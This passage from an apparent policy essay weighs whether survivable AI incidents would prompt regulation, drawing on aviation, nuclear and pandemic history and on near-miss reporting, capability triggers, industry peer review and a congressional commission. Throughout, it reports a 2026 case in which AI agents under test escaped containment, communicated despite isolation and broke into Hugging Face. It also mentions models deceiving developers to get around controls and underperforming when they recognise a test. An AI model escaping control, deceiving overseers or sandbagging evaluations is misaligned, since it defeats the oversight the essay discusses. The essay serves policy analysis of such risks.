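Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about causes is probably the strongest of these. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in January 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable faults in the wiring near a leaking coolant line. Pure oxygen and flammable materials made the fire worse, and the cabin's pressure kept the hatch shut. The engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically trains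 it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was the cause.

The comparison with alchemy goes too far in one respect. METR could reconstruct how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had communicated and how many took part, which is more than an alchemist knew. But no investigator could identify the part of the model responsible, whereas NASA could point to a wire. That may not matter if containment is the right remedy, because containment doesn't depend on knowing why a model misbehaves, but it matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to make a more capable model safe by design.

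Historical cases support the claim that people often learn the wrong lesson from disasters, even in industries that investigate accidents well. Yudkowsky and Soares praise the FAA for its thoroughness, yet after the first 737 MAX crash the agency wrongly concluded that pilots could manage the fault with the right instructions. Congress responded to the September 11 attacks by reorganising an emergency agency that had not failed. But a lesson that doesn't fit the disaster well can still lead to a good rule, as with the American drug law passed in 1962 after thalidomide.

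In August 2025, when the comparable evidence came mostly from laboratories, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted collective indifference. The response in 2026 did not fit that prediction well. When AI agents got out of a test environment, the story dominated the news, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and members of Congress introduced bills within two days. Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper claim, that attention would not lead to restraint on superintelligence, has held up better. The closest thing to such restraint, a ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, has not passed.

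They do see some hope that officials who already want to stop superintelligence could use a small AI disaster to do so, just as officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks. Such officials would be Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, and their preparation would matter more than the nature of the disaster.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions an event would need to meet to produce effective action. The table applies them to a hypothetical cyberattack, carried out largely by AI, that cuts off fuel or electricity.

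| Condition | Meaning | The hypothetical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes. Attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and disrupted American fuel supplies in 2021, without AI agents |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Probably. By Anthropic's account, an AI agent already did most of the work in one operation it disrupted in 2025 |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes, if it lasts for days |
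| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Yes for a single attack, no for a slow rise in attacks |
| Unexpected | It changes what people thought possible | Doubtful, since experts have warned of such attacks for years |
| Attributed | People accept that AI was materially involved | Possible, if investigators or the developer find records |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, because AI is also a means of defence |
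| Response available | A ready policy has well-placed advocates | Partly, since Congress already has bills on reporting and shutdown |

The two earlier attacks show what makes an event visceral. The attack in Ukraine was technically impressive and left about 230,000 people without electricity, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In May 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the queues at petrol stations led the White House to intervene.

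The Colonial Pipeline attack is also a useful test of what would follow. Three weeks after it, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees security for pipelines as well as airports, ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to the government. Its pipeline security guidelines had been voluntary until then. This fast response fits the earlier cases, because an agency already had the authority to act and a remedy available.

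But the order applied to the companies that criminals attack and did not restrict the tools the criminals used. After an attack by AI agents, regulators would have the same powers over pipelines and still no general power over AI developers, so the easiest response would again be to require victims to improve their defenses. People who want stronger infrastructure would consider this a success, but those who want a halt to AI development would call it a failed warning shot. The eight conditions define success as restraint on AI, which is one reason so few events meet them.

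The backlash condition is the hardest to meet, and the response to the July 2026 break-in is a recent example. Soon afterwards Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open AI tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance mostly as lobbying to protect openly available models from new limits. The alliance was an ordinary commercial response that points towards more AI. An older precedent is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which frightened Americans. Within a year Congress had passed a law to expand scientific education, and the country was soon spending far more on rockets.

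A pandemic would be much harder to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with an AI's help might show no sign of it. The best evidence would be the AI developer's records, which it might not have kept and might prefer not to publish. Governments would also turn to AI for vaccines and monitoring during the emergency, when they would be least willing to restrict it.

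The conditions probably work better as a list of weak points than as a test that an event must pass in full. Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry, yet it would do badly on several of them because its physical effects on the public were slight.

### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Some campaigners answer that the comparison with past disasters is misleading. They argue that politicians could wait until the Piper Alpha disaster to act because they were never in danger on an oil platform themselves. An AI that permanently escaped control would threaten politicians and their families along with everyone else. Once they understood this, they would treat it like a possible war with a rival power and act before anyone died.

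The campaigners' best example is the atomic bomb. Governments understood how destructive it would be before anyone detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

That example can be read the opposite way. Governments first used their early understanding of the bomb to build it, fearing that Germany would. The American disarmament plan of 1946 failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union accumulated thousands of weapons. Their first important limits came in 1963, with a direct communications link in June and a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test in August. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a near miss that frightened the leaders personally. The leaders' fear for their own lives may well have helped, but it took a survivable shock to produce that fear.

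COVID-19 is a less encouraging example. The disease put Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, in intensive care in April 2020 and President Trump in hospital that October. Neither illness led to stricter rules on risky pathogen research at the time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it is disputed whether the virus that endangered both men came from a laboratory.

The argument depends on leaders believing in the risk, and Trump has called it a hoax, though he could change his mind and his successors may hold other views. The campaigners have a stronger case when they say that concern about AI has grown quickly in 2026 without any mass casualties. But that growth came partly from the break-in, which was a mild warning shot.

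### Narayanan and Kapoor on gradual change and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise that AI requires exceptional treatment. They call it a "normal technology", meaning that it will transform society as electricity and the internet did. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says the effects will unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

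The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, explains that the case for slow change concerns economic effects, because companies need years to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Readers often take that case to imply that ordinary accidents will give society enough time to learn. But the paper acknowledges that someone who wants to do harm can skip all of those steps. For misuse it relies instead on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

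Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from computer security. On the early internet, self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a short time a teenager could bring down leading shopping websites. Companies responded by repairing software faster, testing it automatically and paying outsiders to report faults, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find such faults far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have gained at least as much from them as attackers have. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would work whether or not AI was involved.

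Narayanan and Kapoor distrust what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on companies that did not cause it, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Commerce Department's controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 arguably had all three. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Wiener would see this as a precaution that created risks of its own.

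They also doubt that limits on AI models can last. Uranium enrichment is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can monitor, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are, by their estimate, only months behind the best. A government that relied on keeping dangerous models out of circulation would face a worse disaster when that failed, because it would have neglected its other defences.

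The Hugging Face break-in supports one argument against restricting AI models, that limits meant to hinder attackers can hinder their victims. According to Platformer, the company could not defend itself with the leading American models and had to use Chinese ones, because the government had made the American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities.

The 737 MAX shows how gradual rollout can help. Only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying when the fault appeared. If Boeing had put all 4,800 in the FAA's projection into service on the first day, the same fault would have caused crashes far more often, leaving the FAA less time to act between them. In the North Sea, likewise, inspectors could study a steady record of small leaks, which a single huge fire would not have given them.

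Neither comparison applies easily to AI. A new model can reach millions of users within days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before one of the models behind them had any customers. Slow adoption gives no protection against an accident inside the developer's systems. Resilience helps in such an accident only if society can absorb the harm. The Knight Institute essay is mainly about human misuse and does not explain how resilience would work against a system that keeps operating against people's will.

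Small accidents do not reliably lead to lessons about large ones either. Occidental changed little after the fatal accident on Piper Alpha in 1987. A gradual beginning also does not settle how a technology will develop. Wiener, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems that nobody has built yet, so years of survivable accidents would fit their views as well as those of Narayanan and Kapoor. A long run of such accidents would be good evidence that q is low for the systems of those years, but much weaker evidence about their successors.

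## Ways to tighten rules before a disaster

Aviation and nuclear power both have systems for learning from near misses, but each industry built its system only after a real accident.

### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to Flying. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots.

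Accident investigators recommended a national reporting system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set one up in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA turned to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's version opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it, and an analyst removes anything that could identify them. The FAA pays for the system and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

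NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received over 2.3 million reports, according to the agency's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

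Near-miss reports achieve little if the regulator does not act on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said, according to FlightGlobal. A working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter. The FAA did neither and closed part of the route only after the crash, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

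NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also faults the Army, which took little part in reporting and did not notice that its helicopters routinely flew too high. In 1974 the warning had not reached the people who needed it, whereas fifty years later the FAA had thousands of warnings. Every encounter had ended safely, which probably made the danger look normal.

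### Scoring how close an accident came

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks near misses. An expert committee recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse events that might have led to a serious accident. The NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

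Plant operators must report certain faults to the NRC. Screeners discard about 85 percent of the reports, and analysts enter the remaining events into a computer model of the plant. They mark the failed equipment as unavailable, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. If a fault leaves two independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, that chance is one in ten thousand. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

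The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 a score of 0.4, meaning an estimated 40% chance of core damage. The Davis-Besse event of September 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scores 0.001. A fault in the emergency pumps at the same plant that December scores thirty times higher. If the NRC had been ranking events this way in 1978, it would have had good reason to look at many others first. The report's list of significant precursors describes the stuck valve at Davis-Besse but omits the operators' decision to cut back the cooling water, which was the real warning. A single score can show how dangerous an event was without showing what was new about it.

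The programme is still running, and NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the combined risk, so fewer near misses do not necessarily mean less risk. The most recent significant precursor on the list is the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002.

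AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). The main laws mostly require reports only after harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, but counts an incident as serious only if harm has occurred. California's SB 53 also requires developers to report one kind of incident that need not have caused harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's definition.

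NASA's system would be harder to copy in AI because there are so few leading developers that removing a company's name from a report would hardly disguise it. A confidential channel for individual employees might work better. The NRC's scores would be even harder to copy. Its analysts know roughly how often a pump fails, but an AI agent that gets past one safeguard, unlike a broken pump, may try to get past the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, found ways to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is.

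### Triggers set in advance

A frontier safety policy commits an AI developer to specific safeguards once its models reach certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls for Chinese regulators to require such policies. It compares this kind of preparation to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

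The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary but helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it sort risks into tiers by capability. They must define at least one tier by capabilities that no current model has, and estimate when their models will reach it. In China, a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

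These triggers have a short record. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. No accident had prompted the change, which is how these triggers are meant to work.

Anthropic's policy had also included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the company removed it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when companies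 are most tempted to neglect safety. In August Anthropic paused some riskier training, but only after its models had broken into real organisations.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic changed its policy. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but each company writes its own framework and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification. A trigger in one of these frameworks is more like a plan than a rule, because the company can change it.

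Even a fixed trigger depends on good tests. A model might perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested, and its capabilities can grow quickly between tests. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow nearly threefold between tests six months apart. Testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began with a test of hacking ability. Companies therefore need strong containment before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold that is supposed to require it.

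### Remedies prepared for the next window

In an April 2026 column in The Progressive, a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers called for legislation "on the shelf" and standing legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced three months later, would grant a version of that authority, and its sponsors could push for it again after the next incident.

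Regulators with emergency powers have used them within days, though not always well. An order to shut down an AI system also works only if the developer still controls the system and officials know whose it is. In the first days after the Hugging Face break-in, nobody knew whose system was involved.

Governments also need to agree which incidents are serious enough to justify emergency action. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination. One idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The equivalents for AI are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer losing control of its model. Any of these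 would count even if nobody had been hurt.

A separate criterion is whether the damage is irreversible. Investigators would check whether people can contain the incident, regain control, and restore the technical systems and the society affected. Another criterion groups incidents with the same cause. For example, xAI's Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The images met the threshold together, though no single one would have.

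The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and the researchers call it a near miss. They chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise is better for finding weak points than for showing how often the criteria would work. Still, by their criteria the Hugging Face break-in would probably have warranted immediate escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

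### Peer review by the industry

In September 2026 David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies set up something like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). He sits on INPO's advisory board. In his account, INPO learns about new risks and leaves binding rules and penalties to the government. He argues that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than useless, and that nuclear self-regulation worked because the industry supplied its best experts.

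AI companies would be reluctant to lend their key engineers to a body that inspects their rivals, or to let trade secrets outside the company. Victor thinks enough top engineers worry about the technology to staff a review body if it pays well. He would start with a few big companies working in the United States and expand later. He likes Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thinks it lacks INPO's independence.

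Companies also need a reason to submit to a self-regulatory body. Victor says that self-regulating industries fear both a disaster and heavier government regulation, and that the American government seems no longer able to threaten AI companies credibly. He argues that the companies must therefore build the body themselves. That does not explain why a company in a fierce race would accept a ruling it dislikes, and he concedes that the incidents so far are probably not enough to prompt a serious system.

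Other pressures could partly replace the threat from Washington. Insurers could charge more to companies that fail a review, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings, but the largest AI companies can absorb many losses themselves. Banks, hospitals and public agencies could refuse to buy from companies that don't join, but their refusal would do little to prevent a dangerous experiment on a model that nobody has bought. California, New York and the EU could accept a good review as evidence of compliance with their own laws, which would make joining worthwhile, though Congress might override the states.

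The most reliable pressure would be a federal law requiring an independent review before companies train or release the most capable AI models. This would arguably no longer be self-regulation, but INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, never worked alone either, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could always close a plant.

Peer review has a second weakness in AI. INPO's teams compare each plant with the industry's best practice, but best practice in AI may not be good enough, because the leading companies have all had trouble containing or testing their models in 2026.

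### A commission before the disaster

Official commissions usually start work after a disaster. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former senior adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to start one on AI now, with a first report due in six months. It would include members of Congress, former officials, independent experts, AI developers and public interest groups. Congress would ask it what the federal government's role should be, what developers and users are responsible for, how companies and governments should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies without waiting for the commission's report.

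Her examples show both the value and the limits of early advice. After the Cold War, a commission proposed turning American intelligence towards new threats such as terrorism, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 still happened years later. In her other example, the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, convened a task force in 2002 that took six months to draw up a plan for agencies to share intelligence. Some agencies began to adopt it before the 9/11 Commission reported.

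Advice given before a disaster fared no better in the earlier cases. The NRC acted on the 1978 advice about precursors only after an accident, and Britain also acted on the Burgoyne committee's call for a single offshore regulator only after an accident.

A commission could be most useful if it settled disputes that would otherwise hold up a bill when a policy window opens. In late 2026 the hardest of these was whether federal AI law should override state law. Baird's four questions do not mention it directly, and if a commission avoided it, Congress could remain deadlocked even with a good report. Opponents could also use the commission as a reason to postpone everything else.

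### Preventing an irreversible incident or responding faster

In the simple model of AI incidents above, a faster response could not reduce the risk below q, the share of serious incidents that are irreversible. Bills drafted in advance, emergency powers and escalation criteria mostly make a response faster or more likely after a survivable incident. A shutdown order issued while people can still control the system is an exception, because it could stop a survivable incident from becoming irreversible.

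Capability triggers and peer review could lower the risk that the first serious incident is irreversible, because they apply while a company is still building or testing a model. To do so, they have to be binding and aimed at the most dangerous systems. A measure that prevented all kinds of serious incidents equally would delay the first one but leave it just as likely to be irreversible. The delay would be valuable only if governments or companies used the time.

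Near-miss reporting can help prevent an irreversible incident if the near misses have the same causes and somebody acts on the reports. But it can also raise q, the chance that the first serious incident is irreversible. Suppose one serious incident in ten is irreversible, and learning from near misses prevents half of the survivable ones but none of the others. Then q rises from 10 to about 18 percent, because fewer survivable incidents occur to warn the public. Preventing accidents is still worthwhile, since the yearly risk of an irreversible incident does not increase, but the loss of warnings is a reason to publish near misses so that they can serve as warnings instead.

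A commission's effect on risk depends on whether Congress adopts its advice before the first serious incident or only afterward.

### Rules written without evidence

The main objection to acting early is that rules written before anyone has seen the harm may target the wrong hazard, cost a great deal and stay in force long after the mistake is obvious. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. It dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front until 1896, even for light motor cars.

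AI law already has a similar problem. California's legislators wrote SB 53 before any well-known case of agents escaping their developer's control, and its loss-of-control clause might not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing could also become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less. Companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may defend it because it keeps out smaller competitors.

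Supporters of early action can reply that regulators can draw the wrong lessons from disasters too, as the FAA's response to the first 737 MAX crash showed. Regulators can also get evidence without waiting for a disaster. The July break-in exposed the weakness in SB 53 without killing anyone, and legislators can now correct it. Rules that require companies to report near misses would produce more evidence of this kind at little cost.

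The objection is therefore weak against near-miss reporting and a commission, which are cheap, easy to end and designed to produce knowledge. It is much stronger against a rule that stops a company from training a valuable model, although such a rule is one of the few that could lower the risk of a first irreversible incident. Supporters of such a rule need to show that a particular capability exists or is close, and that weaker safeguards would not contain it. It is not enough to argue that evidence of irreversible harm would come too late, because that would justify almost any restriction on almost any technology.

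Legislators could also make the strictest rules expire after a few years unless they vote to renew them. This would limit the harm from a badly chosen rule, but it would also give companies a regular opportunity to end a rule that works. If the rule has prevented a catastrophe, its supporters will have no catastrophe to point to. NASA's reporting system has lasted fifty years even though no one has counted the accidents it prevented, but it is cheap and the people it covers like it. A halt to training would be expensive, and the people it covered would probably dislike it.
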